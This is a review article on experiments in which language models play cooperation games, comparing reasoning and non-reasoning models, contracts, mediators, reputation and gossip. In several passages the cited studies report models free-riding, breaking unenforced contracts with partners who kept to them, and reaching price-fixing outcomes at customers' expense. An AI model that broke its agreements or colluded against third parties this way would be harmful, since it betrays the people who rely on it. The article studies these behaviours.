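| **You keep your points** | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |

You finish 50 points better off by keeping your points, whatever the others do. But each of the other three players finishes with 50 fewer, so the group loses 100 overall. If all four players keep their points, each ends with 100 instead of the 200 they would have if everyone contributed.

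### Asking GPT-4o to think first

The prompt gave these rules but no goal, and described everything else, including any future interaction, as uncertain. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 runs when it answered directly.

Li and Shirado then had the model write a fixed number of reasoning steps before choosing. With five or six steps, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%, and longer chains did not bring it back up. With 15 steps, the rate was 33%. In one example, the last of five steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the prompt contained no instruction to be selfish.

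Reflection had a similar effect. After GPT-4o answered as usual, the researchers told it to reflect on its response, consider the outcomes and answer again. Its cooperation rate fell by 57.7%, to roughly 40%. This test is less convincing, because asking a model to answer again may suggest that its first answer was wrong. Asking some copies to answer again without reflecting would have shown how much of the drop came from being asked again.

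### Reasoning and non-reasoning models

The researchers also compared ready-made models from four developers. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player can give 100 points to a partner, who receives 200. The table shows each model's average gift in the dictator game and how many times out of 100 runs it cooperated in the other two games.

| Model | Gift in dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
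|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0% | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7% | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 48.8% | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 27.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking (reasoning) | 32.1% | 96 | 93 |

The reasoning version was less generous in every game, but the size of the difference varied greatly. It was smallest for Claude in the public goods game. Claude also provides the cleanest comparison, because its two versions are the same model with extended thinking on or off. The other pairs are separate models, which may differ in training as well as in how long they reason. DeepSeek V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without a reasoning stage, and Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that other non-reasoning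 models also defect.

The prompt's layout may explain part of the gap for Gemini. "Option A" always meant contributing or, in two further games, punishing. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked Option A in 396 of its 400 two-option decisions, as a model with a strong preference for the first option would. In a different set of games, where Affonso shuffled the options, the same model cooperated only 8.3% of the time. The dictator game avoids this problem because the model names an amount. In that game, the reasoning versions gave 8 to 21 percentage points less.

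Affonso's figures also suggest that thinking affects cooperation less than the OpenAI and Google rows imply. Switching it on lowered cooperation by half a point for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by two points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek R1 cooperated slightly more than V3. These comparisons may understate the effect of thinking if the versions without it also wrote out some reasoning before they chose.

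Li and Shirado found that reasoning models did not consistently punish less than non-reasoning models. In one game, one participant takes points from another, and the model, as a third player, can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. Punishing earns nothing, so a selfish player never does it. GPT-4o punished 98 times out of 100 and the reasoning model o1 only 59 times, but DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, punished every time, slightly more often than V3.

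### Mixed groups over ten rounds

Next, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four, in every possible mix, and ran 100 ten-round games with each mix. They did not tell the models how long the game would last. After each round, they told each model how many others had contributed and what it had earned.

All-GPT-4o groups kept contributing almost every time, while all-o1 groups contributed about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o started at 95% and o1 at 20%. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 somewhat more, and the overall contribution rate ended below 50%.

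In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. Every player receives the same share of the project's returns, so a player who keeps 100 points finishes the round 100 ahead of each contributor. But groups with more copies of o1 earned less in total. The published earnings are 3,932 points for groups of only GPT-4o and 740 for groups of only o1.

Those totals make sense only as gains over what the players would have had if they had kept everything. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's wealth, and four players make 40 decisions in ten rounds, so the largest possible gain is 4,000. If you also count the points they started each round with, the totals are about 7,900 and 4,700, a much smaller relative gap.

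Repetition makes o1's play harder to defend as good reasoning. If all four players use grim trigger, a player can earn 200 a round by cooperating, or 250 once and then 100 a round by defecting. By the formula for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least one third. The prompts left it uncertain whether the game would continue, but after several rounds with the same group, a player had some reason to expect more. However, one copy of o1 could not have made a group of defectors cooperate, because universal defection is also an equilibrium.

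### Adding rewards and punishments

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the players a way to enforce contributions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally among its members.

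In one of the groups, members could then spend a second allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 away. If nobody punished, each of the seven players would end the round with 52 tokens when everyone contributed everything and 40 when nobody contributed.

When all seven players are in the same group, each contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the contributor, so a player gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20. If each of the other six spent one token on punishing that player, the player would lose 18 tokens. The threat of punishment can therefore make it in a player's own interest to contribute, but each member would prefer that the others spend the tokens on punishing.

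The table gives averages over all rounds. A free-rider is a player who contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riders | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
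| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The four non-reasoning models contributed more than all five reasoning set-ups, and their contributions held steady or grew over the game. Only o1-mini, whose contributions declined to zero, matches the paper's subtitle, "Reasoning Language Models Become Free-Riders". At the low and medium settings, o3-mini stayed near 10 tokens whatever happened. The other two, o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting, swung between cooperating and defecting, but the researchers could afford only one run of each.

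More reasoning by o3-mini was associated with larger average contributions, contrary to the main result, but also with lower payoffs. At the high setting, contributions averaging 12.6 tokens should have left each player with about 47.5 tokens, but players ended with 37. Punishment must account for the difference, because a reward only moves a token from one player to another, while each token spent on punishment lowers the two players' combined payoff by 4. GPT-4o contributed less than Llama but earned the most of any model because it almost never punished.

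Every reasoning model in this experiment came from OpenAI, so the results could reflect how one company trained its models in 2024. Non-reasoning models do not always sustain cooperation either. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three of them cooperated about 40–60% of the time at the start of a ten-round public goods game, then cooperated less.

### The reasons the models wrote

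Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked the models to justify every decision in writing and had GPT-4o sort the explanations into categories. When deciding how much to contribute, the four cooperative models appealed to cooperation in 91.5% of their explanations and o1-mini in 28.1%. Free-riding appeared in 28.3% of o1-mini's explanations, compared with 0.1% of the cooperative models', and equilibrium reasoning appeared in 35.9%, compared with 3.6%.

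However, when explaining which group to join, the cooperative models and o1-mini mentioned maximising their own payoff equally often, about 94% of the time, but they differed in how they expected to do it. In one explanation, Llama wrote that contributing everything would raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". On its own, that argument is mistaken, because each token Llama contributes returns less than a token to it. Llama also suggested that a large contribution might earn it rewards from the others, which is a better argument. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini concluded that the best way to maximise its own gain was "to free-ride".

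The non-reasoning models also wrote their reasons before stating a decision, and they still contributed. So writing out some reasoning was not enough to produce free-riding here, although it had been enough for GPT-4o in the one-shot game.

### Calculation, training or a maths exercise

Perhaps reasoning just makes a model better at working out which action gives it the highest payoff. The harmony game results from de Melo and colleagues support this, since only the newer, reasoning models reliably chose the dominant action. A model that calculates well should also cooperate when cooperation raises its payoff, and the reasoning models mostly did so in the study's repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. Gemini 3's stated reason for one cooperative move was that 19 rounds remained.

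The study of visible history by Liu and colleagues also fits this account. When Llama 3.3 70B reasoned in writing, it contributed to the public good 2.9% of the time if it could see no past rounds and 100% of the time if it could see one. The contribution rates of four other models rose by at least 42 percentage points. Players who can't see past rounds can't reward or punish what others did in them, so contributing makes no more sense than it does in a single round.

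Calculation can't explain every failure to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a task in which players lose nothing by helping others, so even a selfish player has no reason to refuse. Some capable models still withheld help. OpenAI's o3 used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in its private reasoning, as if it were bargaining with a rival.

That behaviour might come from training. Developers train reasoning models heavily on problems with a single checkable answer, and the textbook answer to a one-shot public goods game is to contribute nothing. Such training can change how a model approaches a game. In *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), a model trained with reinforcement learning on economics problems drew up game trees and named backward induction without prompting, whereas an earlier version had talked through the payoffs informally.

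*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open-weight models at three stages of training. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds and could see the last 40. In the public goods game, DeepSeekMath-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, contributed 99% of the time after pretraining, 36% after fine-tuning on example answers and 4% after reinforcement learning. But Tülu 3 8B, a general-purpose model, also fell from 98% to 38% and then 30%, while Zephyr-7B rose from 48% to 54% and then 89%. Most kinds of further training seem able to raise or lower contributions substantially. DeepSeekMath's initial 99% may not be good evidence of cooperation, since it was the same however much a contribution returned, and a model that just repeated one option could produce the same result.

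The effect also occurs without training on problems with one right answer. GPT-4o's training had no reasoning stage, but its contributions still fell sharply when Li and Shirado asked it to think in steps. They suggest that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive approach from earlier programs built to win at poker, but they did not test this.

The models may instead have treated the prompt as a maths exercise. The prompts in both 2025 papers resembled one, with rules about points and multipliers, and stated no goal, so the models had to infer what counted as a good answer. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a community project, free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69% to 46%. They describe its behaviour as largely unchanged, and this was a single run, but the drop is large enough to be worth testing properly.

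None of these studies can separate the three explanations, although the experiments needed are fairly simple. De Melo and colleagues propose switching extended thinking on and off in one fixed model, with several reasoning budgets in between. Their check suggests that thinking time is not the whole explanation, because the newer models still beat the older ones in the harmony game when they cut the budget.

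Changing the multiplier would test whether models are calculating their payoffs. If four players' contributions are multiplied by 5, each 100 points returns 125 to the contributor, so a model that is calculating should contribute more the longer it reasons. Researchers could isolate the effect of training by comparing a model just before and just after reinforcement learning on mathematics, holding the length of its reasoning fixed. If models free-ride because they treat the game as a maths exercise, reasoning should lower contributions much less when the same payoffs are presented as an ordinary situation with a stated goal.

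### A target the group must reach

Players can play a group game badly without free-riding. In October 2026, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* reported on five newer models in a collective-risk dilemma, a game that scientists first used to study decisions about climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units towards a common target of 120. If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose what they have left with probability p.

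Splitting the 120 equally costs each player 20 and leaves each with 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, an average of 40(1 − p). The two averages are equal when p is one half. The group does best to pay nothing when p is lower and exactly 120 when p is higher.

With the basic prompt, the five models barely responded to the risk. When copies of the same model played together, four of the five contributed about 20 units each at every risk above zero, and Grok 4.20 contributed far more. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and there was nothing to protect. The researchers then told the models that only their own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution per player.

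| | No risk, basic prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best for the group** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal stopped most of the pointless contributions when the risk was zero. Only GPT-5.6 Luna also moved from a low contribution at 10% risk to the equal split at 90%. Strong risk aversion could explain why Claude and Gemini contributed the full share at 10%, but not why they had earlier contributed at zero. Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly when asked separately which plan had the higher average payoff, and their answers changed with the risk even though their contributions did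 not. They could do the calculation without acting on it, so correct play depends on more than the ability to reason.

The models adapted to one another in simple ways. To measure this, the researchers grouped each model with five scripted partners. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in its contributions, while the level of risk explained almost none. When its partners always contributed the maximum, Luna contributed only 4.5 units, close to the best response of zero. Claude and Gemini contributed more at first but mostly stopped once the target was secured.

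Qwen and Grok kept contributing after the outcome was settled, which no belief about their partners can justify. They are also the only two models that the researchers describe as non-reasoning, but this could be a coincidence because the study included only one model per developer. The prompt did not show the running total, so some of the wasted contributions may be due to arithmetic errors.

Qwen did more damage by usually paying 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth. If the other five players pay 20 units each, the group reaches 118, which is 2 short of the target, and everyone may lose their savings. Groups of Gemini players always reached the target, but with one Qwen player among them they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude players usually had a small surplus that covered the missing 2 units.

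Copying whichever model earns most can make this worse. Within a group, the player who contributes least always has the highest expected payoff, unless failure means certain loss. In a simulated population of six agents that tended to imitate higher earners, Qwen came to dominate. At 90% risk, the models favoured by imitation reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a randomly mixed population of 30, imitation favoured Gemini instead at moderate and high risk, because a model that causes its own groups to fail then has to compete with members of groups that succeeded.

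## Reputation, mediators and contracts as aids to cooperation

In the small populations of the collective-risk game, imitation favoured the model that contributed least because the rules rewarded low contributions, but other rules can reward cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues took four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. To each they added arrangements under which a player who cares only about its own points can still do best by cooperating, and they measured how much each arrangement helped.

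The experiment used five models as six players: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All except the non-reasoning Gemini wrote out their thinking before choosing. The prompt told every player to maximise its own total points. Players gave a percentage for each action, and a program chose an action at random according to those percentages.

The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the simplified trust game and the traveler's dilemma. These are your payoffs in the traveler's dilemma:

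| | Other names $2 | Other names $3 | Other names $4 | Other names $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **You name $2** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **You name $3** | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **You name $4** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **You name $5** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Undercutting a partner who names $5 gains you only 1 point, but naming $5 leaves you 2 or 3 points worse off if your partner names a lower price. A player must therefore be very confident in the other to name $5.

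### The games without any help

When the models played each game once without any aid to cooperation, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Sometimes it worked out which action was dominant and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

Gemini 3 Flash defected whether or not it reasoned, so the gap that Li and Shirado found in 2025 between reasoning and non-reasoning models does not appear here. Tewolde and colleagues suggest this is because developers now train all their models on reasoning written by earlier ones, but the prompt may matter just as much. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, GPT-4o almost always contributed when it had no stated goal and answered directly. Tewolde and colleagues' prompt gave it a selfish goal and asked it to think step by step, and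 either change could have lowered its contributions.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Suppose two players face a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Each player earns 1 point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does.

The first arrangement is repetition. The same two players keep meeting, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and see what happened in the last three rounds. If the other player uses grim trigger, cooperating throughout earns 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points on average. Defecting earns 3 points now and 1 point in every later round, which averages 3 + 0.8 × 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 7 points in total, so a selfish player does better by cooperating.

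Under the reputation mechanism, players change partners at random after every round. A player you defect against may never get the chance to retaliate, but your next partner can see your record. If everyone refuses to cooperate with known defectors, cooperating earns 10 points and defecting earns 7, as before.

A punishment can look like an offence. Suppose Ann defects on Bob, and Carol then punishes Ann by defecting on her. Carol's next partner, Dan, sees that Carol defected, but he can't tell that she had a good reason unless he also knows what Ann did to Bob. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested both a basic record, which shows a partner's own recent matches, and an extended record, which also shows the earlier matches of that partner's opponents, of their opponents, and so on.

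Mediation lets players hand over their move to a third party that follows a published rule. A good rule for this game is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. Your payoffs are then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **You delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player also delegates. This holds only because the mediator defects for a player who delegates alone. If it cooperated instead, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and the other player could exploit the delegator by defecting.

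A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both players sign an agreement that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **You defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A player now earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does, so cooperation is the dominant action. Any payment above 1 point has this effect, because without the payment a player gains 1 point by defecting. If both players defect, the two payments cancel out.

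The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves, one each. All the players then voted for as many proposals as they liked, and the most popular went forward, with ties settled at random. Each player then decided whether to use the winning proposal, by delegating to the mediator or signing the contract. A contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

Letting the players talk first, or having an outsider recommend an action to each of them, would not help, because defection would still be dominant in a game like this one.

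### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers most of these arrangements. If a game has an outcome that every player prefers to one of its Nash equilibria, then repetition, reputation with the extended record, mediation and contracts each make it possible to get that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round has to be high enough.

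The proofs all use a version of grim trigger. With a contract, for example, each player proposes the good contract, votes only for it, signs it and cooperates, but goes back to defecting if anything else happens.

For the basic record, the paper proves only that cooperation can be supported in a Nash equilibrium. The threats that sustain it may not be credible, because Carol damages her own record when she punishes Ann. The models played versions of repetition and the extended record that showed only three past rounds, and the paper proves only this weaker result for those versions too.

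Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every arrangement, not just repetition. If the other player defects instead of delegating to the mediator, you get 1 point whether you delegate or defect. If the other player won't sign the contract, signing it yourself has no effect. But once everyone has signed a good contract, defecting is no longer rational, so players need less trust in each other than they do with repetition or reputation.

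### How much each arrangement helped

In the table below, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are published payoffs rescaled in the same way. The last column gives the average after the researchers let the more successful models spread.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
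|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, basic record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts worked best on average and reputation worked worst. Each match-up ran only three times, so small gaps, such as the near tie between contracts and mediation in the prisoner's dilemma, mean little. The large gaps are more reliable because they come from pooling more than 50,000 decisions.

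The advantage of contracts is clearest in the public goods game. When the game is repeated, one persistent defector in a group of three can cause the other two to stop cooperating. A contract removes the defector's reason to defect.

Repetition did better than contracts in the trust game, possibly because a contract there needs a larger payment. A receiver who keeps everything gains 10 points, so the payment must be at least 10 points to remove the temptation. In the prisoner's dilemma 1 point is enough, and in the public goods game half a point is. The models' proposals follow the same pattern. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, the share was 83% for Claude's proposals and between 50% and 67% for those of the other models.

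A group needs only one good proposal, though, and in most games at least one won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time. The players signed the winning contract even more often. They delegated to a mediator less consistently. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to do so even when it was in their interest, which explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts.

The averages for individual models show who gained:

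| Model | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Gemini could score above 1 because contracts move points between players. If a contract in the prisoner's dilemma charges defectors 5 points, a player who cooperates with a defector ends up with 5 and the defector with −2. Contracts can therefore raise the group's total and still leave one player badly off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point everyone gets when nobody contributes. The margin of error is 0.62, so a single run may have caused most of the loss. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under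 contracts.

Reasoning made little difference to Gemini's scores, which were within 0.09 of each other under every arrangement.

### When the more successful models spread

The researchers used replicator dynamics to imitate a market in which users switch to whichever model earns them the most. They started each of the six players with an equal share of the population and ran the process for 1,000 steps. They could not do this for reputation, because players there meet a changing pool of partners and their scores do not break down into separate match-ups.

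With no arrangement in place, selection removed the little cooperation there was. The other models had been earning extra points by defecting against GPT-4o, which averaged −0.13, less than it would have earned if every model had defected. As GPT-4o died out, the others could no longer earn those extra points, and the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

Defectors earn less under the other three arrangements: repetition, mediation and contracts. With the good mediator in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who delegate get 2 points each, while a player who defects against a delegator gets 1. GPT-4o often failed to delegate, so it earned less than the other models and its share of the population shrank. The remaining models then met reliable partners more often, which raised their earnings and widened their lead. The average rose from 0.70 to 1.00. The same process raised it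 from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition and from 0.80 to almost exactly 1 under contracts.

The population narrowed to models that cooperate well with one another, without any model learning anything. The high final figures therefore show that such a group existed among the six. If people choose their models for price or writing style, the population will stay mixed, and the averages before selection are the better guide.

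Selection can also reverse an early advantage. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started as the second-highest earner and fell to second-lowest by the end.

### Why reputation did worst

In the first round of the games with reputation, when no player had a record, all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected between 50% and 100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Later partners saw those defections in the players' records.

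After that, the models punished defection but did not reward cooperation. They defected 80–100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Part of this difference may reflect a decline in cooperation over time, since partners without a record appear only in the first round. Still, a player has little reason to earn a good record if it brings no reward.

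On average, the extended record did worse than the basic one, even though it should have helped by distinguishing punishment from exploitation. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the extra information became clutter. He argues more generally that an arrangement works better when a model can easily see what the arrangement changes. A contract states the new payoffs, but with a reputation system the model has to interpret a history and guess how others will interpret its own. This fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that several models cooperate less when they can see more of the past.

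The evidence against the extended record is weaker than the averages suggest. Tewolde and colleagues also varied the length of the record and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, where the average payoff runs from 1 (everyone defects) to 2 (everyone cooperates):

| Past rounds shown | Chance of another round | Basic record | Extended record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.49 | 1.54 |
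| 3 | 70% | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 90% | 1.32 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.42 | 1.41 |

Neither the basic nor the extended record is consistently better. With the basic record, the models cooperated less as another round became more likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. But some of the variation looks like noise. The non-reasoning Gemini averaged 1.89 points with two rounds of the extended record, 1.09 with three and 1.80 with four, and there is no obvious reason why three rounds should be so much worse than two or four.

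Reputation worked very well in the researchers' stag hunt, where defection is not dominant and hunting the stag together earns each player 5 points. Players averaged 3.67 points with no arrangement, 4.33 with contracts, and 4.96 and 4.89 with the two kinds of record. A hunter only needs to know that the partner will hunt the stag too, and a record is good evidence of that. In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that your partner will cooperate is not enough, because you still gain by defecting unless you expect later partners to punish you for it.

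### Gossip and a shared standard

The models in these experiments had no agreed rule for judging a player's record. One model might have treated any defection as a bad sign, while another excused defections against defectors. Tewolde names this as another possible reason for the poor results, and a different experiment supports it.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play a donation game, in which one player can give up some of its own payoff to give another a larger benefit. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can never give anything back to the donor. The models were told to maximise their own long-run payoff. When donors knew nothing about how recipients had treated others, six of the eight models never gave anything.

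The researchers then let each recipient post a public message about the donor, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism. Donations rose to between 60% and 100%, depending on the model. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, donations dropped sharply unless the instructions explained which number was good. Even then, several models gave less than they had with full messages. Cooperation therefore seems to have depended on both the facts and a judgement that all the models could understand.

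Gossip also worked fairly well when some players were dishonest. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false complaints about everyone else. Most of the models still earned more than the liars, because they checked the messages against their own experience.

The two studies are not directly comparable because Zhu and colleagues used different models and gave future rounds much more weight, with a discount factor of 0.99 compared with the 80% chance of another round in the other study. A direct test would add messages like these to the records that Tewolde and colleagues used. Tewolde says that his results rank particular versions of each arrangement, not the general ideas behind them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), he and his co-authors later tried another arrangement, in which players learn how similar they are to each other.

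### The reasons the models gave

Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label the models' written reasoning for each decision with any of 15 categories that applied. The most common were maximising one's own payoff and looking for an equilibrium, even when the model went on to cooperate. Fairness and the wish to beat the other player were rare. Under repetition and reputation, the reasoning often concerned whether the model could trust the other player or influence what it did next. Under reputation, 58% of the explanations included uncertainty about the others' intentions, a higher share than under any other arrangement.

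This suggests that the models cooperated because it would earn them more points, as the theory assumes. But the prompt told them to maximise their points, so it is unsurprising that they gave this reason. The non-reasoning Gemini wrote no explanations and did about as well as the version that wrote them, so a model can act on the argument without spelling it out.

### Contracts that nobody enforces

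In all of these games, a program carried out the contracts automatically. Such contracts also seem to help in more complex settings. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, so they often had to trade. A player could promise chips for its partner's later steps, then break the promise after receiving its partner's help.

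Binding contracts removed that risk. In one version, the program moved the promised chips automatically, and a player who no longer had them scored zero. In another, players agreed to hand over some of their points when they reached the goal, so a player who needed help could offer points in return. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading.

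Deployed agents will often have to carry out their agreements themselves. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this in a scenario where a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract lasting several weeks, then decide each week whether to honour it. When their partners kept to the agreement, the models still broke it in 16–90% of episodes. Making the contract easier to fulfil did not stop them.

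A selfish player has good reason to break an unenforced contract, because doing so raises its own payoff, as defecting does in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers told the models not to defect, or described institutions that gave them an incentive to comply, the defection rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models also earned significantly less.

The models sometimes struggled to write a good contract. Prices, spoilage and delivery losses varied at random, and in one of the most unpredictable settings only three of the nine pairs of models agreed on terms that benefited both sides. The models rarely included a clause about what to do if something went wrong unless the prompt suggested it.

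Enforcement also makes harmful agreements more dependable. Tewolde and colleagues present the traveler's dilemma as two sellers setting prices, so the "cooperative" outcome is for both to keep prices high. Contracts moved the models 71% of the way to that outcome, which amounts to price-fixing at the customers' expense.

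## Playing against a copy of oneself

Contracts, mediators and repetition encourage cooperation by changing the game. There is also an argument for cooperating in the unchanged game if you know that the other player reasons exactly as you do. You can then expect it to make the same choice as you, and you both earn more if that choice is to cooperate. Among people this is mostly a philosophical puzzle, but two AI agents often run on the same model. Two studies from August 2026 tested whether models act on this argument.

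### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of magazine columns, called this kind of reasoning superrationality. For a 1983 column, he asked twenty friends to each choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) as their move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would get $95.

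Hofstadter compared the problem to arithmetic. Two children who have never met will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, even though neither influences the other. If reason alone settles what to do in the game, then all rational players reach the same answer, so either they all cooperate or they all defect. They do better by cooperating, because each player gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect.

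Hofstadter's friend Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, because "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". This is the usual argument that defection is dominant. Of the first seven friends whose replies he describes, five defected, and one of the two cooperators had flipped a coin.

Philosophers still disagree about whether you should cooperate with an exact copy of yourself in a prisoner's dilemma. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice brings about, so it recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory also counts what your choice tells you about the world. It recommends cooperating, because your cooperation is evidence that your copy is cooperating too. Philosophers on the two sides can agree on every fact about the game and still disagree about whether the correlation between the two choices is a reason to cooperate.

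The assumption that both players choose alike is more realistic for software than for Hofstadter's friends, but it is not always exactly true. Two copies of a model with the same prompt have the same probability p of cooperating, but at a temperature above zero they sample independently, so their choices can differ. With Hofstadter's payoffs, each copy then earns 1 + 3p − p² on average. This average increases with p, so the best rule for both to share is still to cooperate with certainty.

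### Thirteen models that know they face themselves

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play one-shot games without exchanging messages. They told each copy to maximise its own reward and informed it that the other player ran the same model. Each copy then gave a probability for each action. They tested two commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 11 small open-weight models.

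Their opening example is a battle of the sexes:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

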